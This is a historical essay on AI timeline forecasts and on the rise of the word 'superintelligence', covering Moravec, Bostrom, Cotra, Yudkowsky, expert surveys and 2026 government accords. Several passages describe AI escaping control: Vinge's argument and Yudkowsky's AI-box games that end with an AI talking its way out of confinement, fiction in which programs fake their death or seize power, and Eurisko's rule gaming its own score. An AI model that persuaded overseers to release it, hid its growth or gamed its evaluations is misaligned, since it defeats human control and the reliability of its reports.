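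Moravec estimated the growth rate by plotting the computing power that $1,000 would buy, using 150 machines built from 1900 to 1997. That power doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. Engineers were warning that chips would soon reach their limits, but he pointed out that they had written similar articles in the mid-1970s, when research laboratories already had solutions. He concluded that cheap machines would match the brain in the 2020s. In 1988 he had expected a $10,000 computer to reach his lower estimate of the brain's computing power by about 2020 or 2030.

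Moravec's date moved from the 1980s to the 2020s, partly because the early date was for a machine costing billions and the later one for a machine that anyone could buy. He thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans" were available.

### Vinge and Kurzweil

Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, based his forecast "largely" on the steady improvement of hardware. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He described an argument about the brain's computing power at an August 1992 workshop but gave no estimate of his own. Most participants accepted Moravec's view that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. Some thought the largest computers were already within a factor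 of 1,000. Others suspected single nerve cells did much more computing than generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of $10^{10}$.

Such a gap would take 33 doublings to close, or 33 to 50 years at the usual rates. Vinge thought it might never close, because people would reach the limit of what they could design without help from intelligent machines. He also expected many false starts with the software, so that thinking machines would arrive only after hardware was well ahead of the brain, though he did not estimate this delay. His thirty years ended in March 2023 without a machine that surpassed people generally, but his outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed.

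Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on reading machines and speech recognition, made the most detailed forecast of this kind in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He estimated that the brain performs $10^{16}$ calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2020. He thought the computing a dollar could buy was doubling roughly every year, and that the doubling time was getting shorter. He also allowed time for scientists to work out the brain's methods from better scans. He predicted human-level AI for 2029 and the singularity for 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence produced in a year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence of 2005.

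| Forecast | Brain, operations a second | Computing growth | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | $10^{13}$ | Long-run fall in cost | $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| Vinge, 1993 | No figure of his own | Steady hardware trend | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | $10^{14}$ | Doubles every 12 months | Cheap hardware in the 2020s |
| Bostrom, 1998 | $10^{14}$ to $10^{17}$ | Doubles every 12 to 18 months | Supercomputer between 2004 and 2024 |
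| Kurzweil, 2005 | $10^{16}$ | Doubles about yearly, and speeding up | $1,000 hardware about 2020, human-level AI in 2029 |

Moravec's and Bostrom's dates in the table are for hardware alone, while Vinge's is for an intelligence greater than human intelligence. A hardware date can be right even if the hardware doesn't lead to a machine with that intelligence.

### Bostrom's case worked through

Bostrom took Moravec's $10^{14}$ as his lower figure. He got the upper figure by multiplying $10^{11}$ nerve cells by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal. The product is $2.5 \times 10^{17}$, which he rounded to $10^{17}$. The upper figure would be enough to simulate every cell individually, while the lower would be enough if an efficient program could replace groups of about 1,000 cells. He thought the true value might be well below the upper figure, since large pools of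 cells often fire together to make a signal stand out from the noise.

In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer did $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ operations a second. A yearly doubling is very nearly a thousandfold increase in ten years, so the waits are

$$10 \times \frac{\log_{10}(10^{14} / 1.5 \times 10^{12})}{3} \approx 6 \text{ years}$$

$$10 \times \frac{\log_{10}(10^{17} / 1.5 \times 10^{12})}{3} \approx 16 \text{ years}$$

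That points to the beginning of 2004 and of 2014. With a doubling time of 18 months, the waits are about 9 and 24 years. Bostrom gave 2004 and 2015 for the faster rate and 2008 and 2024 for the slower, so his dates are up to two years later than the calculated ones. He allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get computers as fast as the best supercomputers.

Bostrom's forecast also depended on software, which he hoped could be developed by copying the brain's basic methods. He argued that the brain might need only a few learning rules, because the cortex is so flexible. When visual signals were rerouted to the auditory cortex in newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. If experience organises most of the cortex, scientists have less inborn structure to discover. He suggested that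 they would know enough by about 2012, but called this "a wild guess".

Bostrom doubted that backpropagation would work for large networks. He said that it worked for up to a few thousand artificial cells but didn't "scale well", and that it needed a detailed error signal which real situations rarely supply. This was a reasonable reading of the networks of the time, but developers now use backpropagation to train networks with many billions of connections. When a network is trained to predict text, the next word provides the error signal. The training method was therefore one that Bostrom already knew about, and it owed very little to the neuroscience he was waiting for.

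In 2008 Bostrom explained that his 1998 paper had outlined "the case for" superintelligence by 2033, and that one could also outline a case against it. He put the probability of superintelligence by that date below 50 per cent. People who cite the paper as a firm prediction overlook this explanation, though it came ten years later.

### What the fast machines could do

IBM's Blue Gene/L passed $10^{14}$ operations a second in 2005 and had reached $2.6 \times 10^{14}$ by October. Bostrom reported this in a postscript and added that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. Also in October 2005, a driverless car from Stanford won a desert race of about 130 miles. Chess programs could beat the best players, but no program could hold a sensible conversation on any topic a person chose.

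The Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight had a theoretical peak above $10^{17}$ operations per second in 2016, and IBM's Summit passed $10^{17}$ on a standard test in 2018. From December 1997 to June 2018, the speed of the fastest machine doubled about every 15 months, midway between Bostrom's two rates, so he had forecast the hardware well. But the hardware did not produce human-level AI. By 2018, neural networks could translate everyday text fairly well, classify photographs about as accurately as people on one well-known test, and beat the best Go players, but no system could do most human jobs.

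These supercomputers ran mostly scientific and weapons simulations, as Moravec had expected, but AI researchers could soon get similar computing power cheaply. In a separate review of AI timelines, Muehlhauser (2016) reports a 2015 calculation by AI Impacts that, on Moravec's estimate, a brain's worth of computing already cost about $3 an hour. That is less than most workers earn in rich countries, so if speed had been the only obstacle, companies could have started replacing people straight away. Using higher estimates from a workshop on brain simulation, the same group calculated that an AI might compete with a person earning $100 an hour sometime between 2027 and 2055.

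Small brains are an even simpler test. In 1998 Moravec rated a robot running at 100 million instructions a second as the mental equal of a housefly. Muehlhauser quotes the objection that computers have probably long matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain, but nobody knows how to build tiny robots that find their own energy and build homes together in the wild. Both the robot's body and its program are hard to make. Muehlhauser puts very little weight on such forecasts, because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by many orders of magnitude and better algorithms can make up for slower hardware.

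### The computation that training needs

A computer as fast as a brain would still have to learn. If it did $10^{14}$ operations a second and learned as efficiently as a child, its education would take twenty years, or about $6.3 \times 10^8$ seconds, and use about $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Researchers who wanted to finish in three months would need a computer 80 times as fast, which is another 6.3 doublings in speed. If their method also needed 1,000 times as much experience as a child, they would have to wait for ten more doublings.

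Together these add 16 to 24 years to the forecast, which would move Bostrom's first dates from 2004 and 2008 to about 2020 and 2032. The factor of 1,000 is only an example, but it shows that the missing part of the calculation can easily change the forecast more than disagreements about the brain's speed do.

Moravec predicted that large computers at the factory, perhaps with 1,000 times a robot's power, would learn from big collections of examples, and that manufacturers would then copy the results into every robot, much as companies now train a language model once and run many copies. But he gave a date only for the cheap computer inside the robot, not for the factory computer that had to come first.

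Robin Hanson asked Moravec which computer matters if the speed of AI research depends on hardware, the typical researcher's or the fastest one that any researcher can use (Hanson and Moravec 1998). Hanson noted that if it was the typical one, a funder could speed up progress by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Something a little like this has happened since, with a handful of companies putting vast amounts of hardware into single training runs, though they have also hired many researchers.

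### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, set out to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how many operations it would take to train such a system and when someone would be able to pay for them, rather than when a computer would run as fast as a brain.

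She used six "biological anchors". The lowest is the computation that one brain does while a person grows up. At $10^{15}$ operations a second for $10^9$ seconds, or about 32 years, this comes to $10^{24}$. The highest is everything that the nervous systems of our ancestors computed during evolution, about $10^{41}$. Another anchor takes the size of the network from the amount of information in the human genome. The other three, to which she gave most of the weight, assume a network that does roughly as much computing as a brain. They differ in how long the system has to work before it finds out whether it did well:

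$$\text{training operations} = F \times H \times N$$

Here $F$ is the number of operations per second of the system's experience, $H$ is the length of one example in seconds and $N$ is the number of examples. If $F = 10^{16}$ and $N = 10^{15}$, which are round numbers close to hers, one-second examples require $10^{31}$ operations. If each example lasts a day, or about $10^5$ seconds, the total is $10^{36}$. An example is very short when the task is predicting the next word, but might last months when the task is running a research project.

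Cotra then estimated how quickly hardware would get cheaper, how much computation better algorithms would save, and how fast companies would raise their spending. Combining all this gave an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050. The anchors cover seventeen orders of magnitude, so her result depends heavily on the weights she gave them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that Moravec had already tried this kind of reasoning and that it doesn't work. An engineered system uses computation differently from a brain or evolution, so he saw no reason why the amount used by either should predict how much the system needs. This is a strong objection to treating any one anchor as the answer. Cotra's wide range partly allows for it, but she still had to assume that the answer probably lay somewhere between the anchors.

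In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She now thought that AI able to automate much of AI research could be enough to transform the world, and that training on short tasks might produce it. Neural networks had also kept improving as developers made them larger. In a published discussion in November 2023, she gave a median of about thirteen years until AI could do 99 per cent of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. That would be about 2036, though her report had forecast a different milestone.

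The largest training runs passed $10^{24}$ operations in the early 2020s and $10^{26}$ by 2025. Passing the lowest anchor did not produce a machine that could do everything an educated adult can, but systems trained with about a hundred-thousandth of the $10^{31}$ operations in the one-second example were already doing a lot of skilled work. Both facts count against deriving a date directly from biology, and the second is a reason to expect earlier dates than Cotra gave in 2020.

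### What the hardware forecasts got right

The best defence of these forecasts is that machines did need far more computing power than the early researchers had. GPT-3, the 2020 language model, took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train. Dividing by the speed of earlier machines, and generously assuming that they could have used all of it and had enough memory, gives these training times:

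| Machine | Operations a second | Time to train GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical AI researcher's computer, 1970s | $10^6$ | About 10 billion years |
| Fastest supercomputer, 1997 | $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ | About 6,300 years |
| Blue Gene/L, 2005 | $2.6 \times 10^{14}$ | About 37 years |
| A machine at Bostrom's upper figure | $10^{17}$ | About 35 days |

McCarthy's belief that existing computers were sufficient therefore looks wrong, at least for the methods that have worked so far. Someone may yet find a more efficient algorithm, but it would have to need vastly less computation to run on a 1970s computer.

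Slow hardware also helps explain why AI made so little progress for so long. In a passage Bostrom quotes, Moravec points out that researchers' budgets fell about as fast as the price of computing. Researchers used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $100,000 minicomputers by the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade, so their machines ran at about a million instructions a second throughout. The machines became faster in the 1990s, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer cars over long distances. Bostrom concluded that AI's past failure was weak evidence against its future success, because slow hardware, the main cause of that failure, was disappearing.

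The trend was also far easier to measure than progress in software. Moravec had nearly a century of data on computer prices and speeds, and his forecast for cheap hardware was about right. By the early 2020s, a graphics card costing less than $1,000 could do around $10^{14}$ low-precision operations a second. Kurzweil's forecast of $10^{16}$ for the same money in 2020 was roughly a hundred times too high. Such a card can run a small language model, but training GPT-3 on it would take about a century.

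## How "superintelligence" replaced "ultraintelligent machine"

People still use Good's phrase "intelligence explosion", but few now use his term "ultraintelligent machine". The word that replaced it, "superintelligence", was in print more than a century before Good's paper, and for most of its history it had nothing to do with computers.

### God, insight and clever people

*Superintelligence: From the divine to the digital and back again* (Nerlich, 2024) traces the word through the Oxford English Dictionary. The dictionary's earliest example, from 1822, is about "divine superintelligence". At that time a superintelligence was a spiritual being, usually God. From 1839 writers also used the word for an ability to understand things beyond the normal human range through spiritual or paranormal insight. By about 1876 it could simply mean great intellectual power. In an example from 1916, the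 writer mocks the Germans' belief in their own "super-intelligence", and one from 2007 describes the science and computer whizzes in films.

Good's term "ultraintelligent machine" refers to an object that somebody builds. "Superintelligence" can mean a being or an ability, and neither has to involve a machine. This flexibility probably helped the word spread. It also makes it easy to shift from discussing a particular system to discussing a general level of performance.

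Nerlich also searched Nexis, a database of news articles. The earliest use she found in English-language news is from a 1977 review of *Michaelmas*, a novel by Algis Budrys about a newsman who secretly runs world events with the help of a self-aware AI that started out as a telephone gadget. By 1981 a newspaper was using the word for something that people might really build. According to the article, people would have to decide whether to do so "either decades or centuries from now". Good had been much less cautious in 1970, when he expected the machine in about 1994.

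In Google's collection of scanned books, the frequency of "superintelligence" stays low until about 2014, when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, and then increases quickly. The number of news articles using the word starts to grow at about the same time and rises sharply around 2022, which Nerlich thinks is probably because of ChatGPT. The timing fits both explanations, but these counts can't separate uses of the word for the idea from mentions of Bostrom's bestselling book. Google searches are even harder to interpret because they peaked in 2020, when a comedy film called *Superintelligence* came out. News databases also add publications over time, so the number of articles can rise even if journalists don't use the word more often.

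### Novelists, von Neumann and Vinge

Good's 1965 paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Most earlier writers on the subject had worried that machines would threaten human survival. lukeprog begins his timeline in 1863 with Samuel Butler, who feared that machines would become the dominant beings on Earth and wanted people to destroy them all. In a Karel Čapek play staged in 1921, robots wipe out humanity.

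Novelists kept writing about the danger after Good's paper. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), an American defence computer discovers a Soviet counterpart, and the two link up and take control of the world. Good had imagined a similar merger four years earlier as a route to world government, but in Jones's novel that government is a dictatorship. The name seems to be a coincidence, because the wartime Colossus that Good had worked on was still secret.

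Maxwell Cade made a similar argument in 1966 that did not depend on the machine being hostile. He argued that a government that builds a superhuman adviser can either withhold information from it and get poor advice, or tell it everything and in effect give it control of the country. But a country that refuses to build one will fall under the power of those that do. Cade concluded that the Earth would end up under a single central authority.

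Good advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and You On AI's *I. J. Good* credits him with helping Kubrick imagine its murderous computer, HAL 9000. It is unclear how much of HAL came from Good. But in Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, Minsky and Good make HAL possible by discovering in the 1980s how to grow neural networks automatically, so HAL is a learning network of roughly the kind Good described in 1965. Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977) features a different sort of machine, a program that spreads from computer to computer, works out how to make itself more intelligent and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret.

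The word "singularity" came from mathematicians. After John von Neumann died in 1957, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technology changing human life faster and faster, until it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, credits von Neumann with introducing the concept, based on this passage. Vinge quotes the same passage in his 1993 essay but notes that von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary technical progress. So Ulam's recollection is poor evidence that von Neumann expected machines to become more intelligent than people.

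Vinge combined Ulam's singularity with Good's explosion. He argued that animals adapt mostly by natural selection, which has to try out each change in the real world, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would be an equally large advance, and they would also speed up the creation of more intelligent machines. The comparison works best for problems that can be solved by thinking. It works less well for problems like developing a new drug, where a simulation is limited by what its designer already knows about the body.

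Vinge mostly wrote about "superhuman intelligence", which he thought could arise in machines, in people with computers attached to their brains, or in biologically enhanced people. Bostrom's later term "superintelligence" covers nearly the same range. Vinge also thought Good had described the runaway correctly but had not followed up its most disturbing consequences. He argued that the kind of machine Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

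Vinge also didn't think that locking the machine up would work. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Every hour for the captors would give the prisoner about 114 years to plan. He thought the prisoner would eventually come up with some "helpful advice" that led to freedom.

Vinge believed that science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first, because their job was to extrapolate. They kept meeting "an opaque wall across the future", which was getting closer. In 2010, in notes for a talk called *The Technological Singularity*, he still stood by the dates he had given in 1993.

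### The Extropians and the plan for a seed AI

In the 1990s the idea spread mainly through email. The Extropians were a mostly American group of technological optimists who wanted to use science to lengthen human lives and increase human abilities, an outlook they called transhumanism. They started a mailing list in 1991. According to lukeprog, many of the arguments that Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others later published began as discussions on the list. The early posts were private by agreement, so it may no longer be possible to find out who thought of which argument.

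Yudkowsky wrote the first version of his essay *Staring into the Singularity* in November 1996, when he was 17. In the passage that Laurel Papworth's blog reproduces, he begins with the rule that computing speed doubles every two years. He then supposes that machines as capable as people take over the research. After two years their speed doubles, so the next doubling takes them only one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

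$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4$$

An unlimited number of doublings can fit into four years only if research consists entirely of thinking. If making and testing each new chip takes a month, however fast its designers think, twelve doublings take at least a year. Speed could still increase up to 4,096 times in that year, but it would never become infinite.

Yudkowsky put the singularity in 2021, using the methods of the hardware forecasters, and added that he would like to do it sooner. Over the next few years he gave several other dates, which were not all the same kind of claim:

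| Written | Event | Date | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 or later | Singularity | 2021 | Extrapolation from computing speed |
| October 1999 | First run of a self-improving AI | January 2008 | A timeline he hoped for |
| January 2000 | Singularity | 2010, preferably 2005 | Target for a project |
| January 2000 | AI | 2020 | Best guess if nobody speeded things up |

The 2008 date comes from *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a future history in which a "Singularity Institute" borrows the world's spare computing time. The institute did not exist yet. Yudkowsky proposed founding such an institute in *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) and announced the plan to the Extropians on New Year's Day.

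Yudkowsky based his target dates on a race with nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule. He expected it by about 2010 and thought it would lead to a war that might kill everyone. He believed a superhuman mind could prevent this, but that AI would come ten years too late at the current rate. Copying human minds into computers would take until about 2040, too late for any amount of effort to get it done before nanotechnology arrived. He therefore called 2010 the "probable deadline" and said that it was not the most likely date, so it is a little unfair to list it among his failed predictions. But his guess of 2020 for AI was a real forecast, as was his date for nanotechnology, which has not produced the weapons he feared. He later recalled that he had once given a range of 2005 to 2020 for the singularity, which he got by widening his real guess of about 2008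 to 2015 until a date outside the range seemed unlikely.

The plan was to build a seed AI, a program designed from the start to improve its own design. It would begin less intelligent than a person, study its own code, find a change that made it better at this work, and rewrite itself. The improved program could then find changes that the earlier one had missed. Minsky had expected something similar in 1966. Yudkowsky added a practical argument for starting with programming. People have no part of the brain devoted to computer code, so he compared a human programmer to a blind painter, and thought that an AI could have an advantage at programming long before it was good at anything else. He wanted the early versions to be useful by finding bugs in ordinary software. His expectations about programming have proved much more accurate than his dates.

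Yudkowsky's best example of a seed AI was Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. Eurisko used rules of thumb to design things such as electronic circuits and fleets for a war game, and some of its rules could change other rules. Yudkowsky relied on Lenat's papers because, he complained, nobody outside could examine the program. Lenat reported a failure in which one rule gained a high score by adding its own name to the list of rules responsible for useful discoveries. A program that rewrites itself needs a way to tell real improvements from changes that merely raise its score, and Eurisko depended on Lenat to notice the difference.

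Seed AI is a different kind of machine from the one in Good's paper. Good wanted a huge network, trained like a child, whose builders might never understand how it worked. Yudkowsky wanted a program that people had designed carefully and that understood its own design. He dismissed the view that AI needed only "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". What it needed was a great deal of brilliant programming, so he estimated that about $100,000 would be enough to start, with $300,000 available to keep two programmers going for three years. Good had thought in terms of £100 million. (Yudkowsky did expect to rent a supercomputer later.)

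Later summaries often credit Good with Yudkowsky's version. In Pueyo's chronology, Good proposes an AI that becomes an ultraintelligent machine by repeatedly improving itself. Yudkowsky says on his website that Good coined "intelligence explosion" for the idea that a smart enough AI could rewrite itself. In the 1965 argument, however, Good mentioned self-improvement only as an aside. His argument requires people to build the ultraintelligent machine first, while the later version can start with a much weaker machine.

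### From building the machine to warning about it

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. He had met Brian Atkins on the Extropians' mailing list. According to the online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's stated purpose until 2006 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. In 2001, when the institute became a tax-exempt charity, Yudkowsky announced that its long-term aim was to bring about the singularity directly. *Wired* profiled him that April in *Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001).

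Yudkowsky changed his mind about the danger of superintelligence between 2000 and 2003, coming to believe that a superintelligence would not necessarily share human morality, however clever it was. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he had already treated benevolence as something designers have to build in, because an AI's psychology need not resemble a person's. If that is right, building a superintelligence as fast as possible is no longer an obvious way to save the world.

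He also tried to test Vinge's claim that a superintelligence could talk its way out of confinement. In 2002 he played an imprisoned AI in two typed conversations, each with a volunteer as the guard. Both guards let him out, and so did another in 2005. He later wrote that he had lost two further games and then stopped. Because the volunteers were interested in the subject and he never released the transcripts, the five games are little evidence about what a real machine could do, but they weaken the claim that nobody would ever let one out.

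Bostrom followed a similar path inside a university. His 1998 paper is mostly about when superintelligence might arrive. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he lists a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might end. In his example, someone tells it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and published his book *Superintelligence* in July 2014. The institute closed in 2024.

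The argument that people needed intelligent machines to survive persisted during these years. In 1988 Moravec argued that only a growing, highly capable culture could expect to survive viruses and asteroids, so people had little choice but to build intelligent machines, even though the machines threatened them too. In 2000 Yudkowsky still thought that AI was the way to escape extinction. The emphasis shifted towards danger mainly because Yudkowsky and Bostrom no longer assumed that a superintelligence would want to help.

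Academic researchers were slower to accept the idea. A panel of leading AI researchers that met in 2008 and 2009 seems to have taken human-level AI for granted but was sceptical about an intelligence explosion. The subject suddenly became respectable in 2014. In April, according to Pueyo's chronology, Stuart Russell and three physicists, including Stephen Hawking, published an article calling it a mistake to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. In October Elon Musk guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat, and in January 2015 Bill Gates said he was concerned too. The article came out three months before Bostrom's book, so the book can't have started this change on its own.

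By then Yudkowsky's institute had given up the word "singularity", taking its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at the start of 2013. Yudkowsky explains on his website that "singularity" had picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations" and that his work had little to do with the growth of computing power. His 1996 essay had opened with that growth, but he has disowned most of what he wrote before 2002.

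### How scholars explain the spread

Sociologists of expectations study how predictions affect the people who hear them. Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente set out the approach in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006). A prediction can attract money and recruits and put pressure on rivals. Once enough people accept it, others have to act as if it will come true, because they can't risk being left behind.

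Warnings about superintelligence seem to have drawn people and money into building it as effectively as promises did. Shane Legg, whose 2008 doctoral thesis was titled *Machine Super Intelligence*, co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and others. Legg and Hassabis approached the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Institute's annual conference. In a February 2015 blog post, Sam Altman praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Ten months later he helped to found OpenAI. In 2023 he wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind to get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI, though he may have been teasing one of his fiercest critics.

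The theory explains how both true and false expectations spread. Nanotechnology also attracted governments and investors around 2000, but the molecular weapons Yudkowsky described did not arrive. The amount of money invested in superintelligence today is therefore only weak evidence that anyone is close to building it, though it isn't evidence that they will fail.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argues in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec and Kurzweil retell Jewish and Christian stories about the end of the world, in which people leave a corrupt world and receive new bodies in a perfect one. Nerlich has a similar worry that the word "superintelligence" may be drifting back to its 1822 meaning, and quotes a recent description of artificial superintelligence as an "inexhaustible, hyper-intelligent super-being". The resemblance to religion is real, and Good himself liked to call his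 machines oracles. This resemblance may explain why some people find the idea attractive, but it isn't evidence about whether a machine could design a better one.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, make the most hostile case against building AGI in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, Extropianism and effective altruism. They argue that these movements inherited their goals from twentieth-century eugenics and now drive the race to build AGI. In their view, companies should build systems for well-defined tasks, which engineers can test properly, instead of a system meant to do everything.

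This history has more support than some of its critics allow. The same few dozen people appear on the Extropians' list, at the Singularity Institute and among Bostrom's colleagues. Good wrote about breeding people for intelligence, and Bostrom about selecting embryos for it. But James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, replied in 2023 that the label lumps together people with opposing politics and treats their acquaintance as a conspiracy. The history also leaves out a good deal, including that Turing and Good had the idea decades before there were any Extropians, and that the steep rise in news coverage around 2022 followed the release of a product that millions of people could try.

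Pueyo, an ecologist, accepts that superintelligence may be coming and objects to how Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe the problem. They ask how to give a machine the right goals. He asks what would happen if engineers solved that problem in an economy that left everything to the market. The earnings that firms keep are, in a simplified form of his equation,

$$RE = F - wL - (i + \delta)K - g$$

where $F$ is what they produce, $wL$ is wages, $iK$ is payments to the owners of capital, $\delta K$ is the wear on that capital and $g$ is taxes. If firms that keep more of their earnings grow faster, competition will favour those that pay less to workers, governments and eventually their own shareholders. Nobody has to program a machine to harm people for this to happen. It is a thought experiment with no data behind it, and it depends on governments standing aside. But it does show that a superintelligence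 could do exactly what its owners wanted and still leave everyone worse off, including them.

### Companies and governments adopt the word

Companies began to use "superintelligence" for their own plans in 2023. That May, Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations, whereas Good had compared his machine with only one person at a time. In July OpenAI set up a team to work out within four years how to control such systems, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. OpenAI said it used "superintelligence" rather than "AGI" to stress a much higher level of capability. It dissolved the team less than a year later, after both its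 leaders had left.

One of them, Sutskever, co-founded a company called Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, with safe superintelligence as its only planned product. That September, Altman wrote in a post that Nerlich quotes that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", though it might take longer. Three thousand days from then would be December 2032.

Meta gathered its AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" that would help them reach their goals and be better friends. Microsoft announced its own superintelligence team that November. Good had wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations. Zuckerberg's helpful companion and Bostrom's world-changing intellect seem to be different things, unless billions of people are each to control something far more intelligent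 than themselves.

Opponents of superintelligence also adopted the word. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and strong public support. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, which is closer to Good's definition than to anything in Zuckerberg's letter. A law based on this definition would need a way to tell when a system was about to meet it, and there is no agreed method.

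Governments also took up the term in 2026. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. A company could set up all of these without ever building a superintelligence.

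The United States and China use different names for their AI talks. After a summit in September, Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to Axios (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, and a Reuters report on the same talks, the United States says both sides agreed to the term, while Beijing said that it valued Washington's use of it. In its own statement, which The Express Tribune (2026) covered in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, China calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", a name that does not imply that superintelligence is coming.

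On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, 2026, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*). The American government writes the term as two words in all three names, so a search for "superintelligence" like Nerlich's would miss them.

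## What experts expected, and how past forecasts scored

Good, Moravec and Yudkowsky all chose to publish dates for thinking machines, and people who do that may not be typical of experts. Surveys also reach researchers who would never have written down a forecast on their own. But surveys don't make anyone better at forecasting, and their results depend heavily on who replies and how the question is worded.

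### The first polls

In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher who had worked with Turing and Good at Bletchley Park, polled 67 British and American computer scientists in or close to AI. He asked how many years it would take to build computers with the intelligence of an adult human. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) gives the results as 27 per cent for 20 years or less, 32 per cent for 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent for more than 50. Müller and Bostrom give smaller percentages, but these add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of respondents.

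*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that most of Michie's respondents expected to wait 50 years or more. This seems to contradict Muehlhauser, but both descriptions are fair if respondents had to choose from the points on Michie's graph, which are 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years. Someone who chose 50 might then have meant 35. The respondents who chose 20 years or less were wrong.

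Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the question until 2005. The small polls that followed gave very different results. At a 2006 meeting at Dartmouth for the field's fiftieth anniversary, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41 per cent chose "more than 50 years" and another 41 per cent chose "never". Three years later, 21 people at a conference on AGI gave even odds of a machine doing Nobel-level research by 2045. The difference reflects who was polled, since most people who go to a conference on AGI think it can be built, and not anything that happened in AI between 2006 and 2009.

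### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom had the same problem when they surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013. They asked when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do most human professions, and how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching that level. The table gives the median answers.

| Group | Answered | Human-level date | Superintelligence within 30 years |
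|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% |

In the bottom row, which people usually quote, 42 per cent of the answers came from the AGI conferences, and every other group gave a later date. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, and their invitation mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence. Hubert Dreyfus, who had given a keynote at the first conference, refused to fill in "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not answered and got three replies, too few to show whether sceptics were less likely to answer.

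Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts. He suspected that researchers who didn't work on AGI would be more cautious. In his own survey, the median date was 2061 for AI experts, 2065 for roboticists and 2039 for non-experts. The non-experts' date was close to the one given by participants at the AGI conferences.

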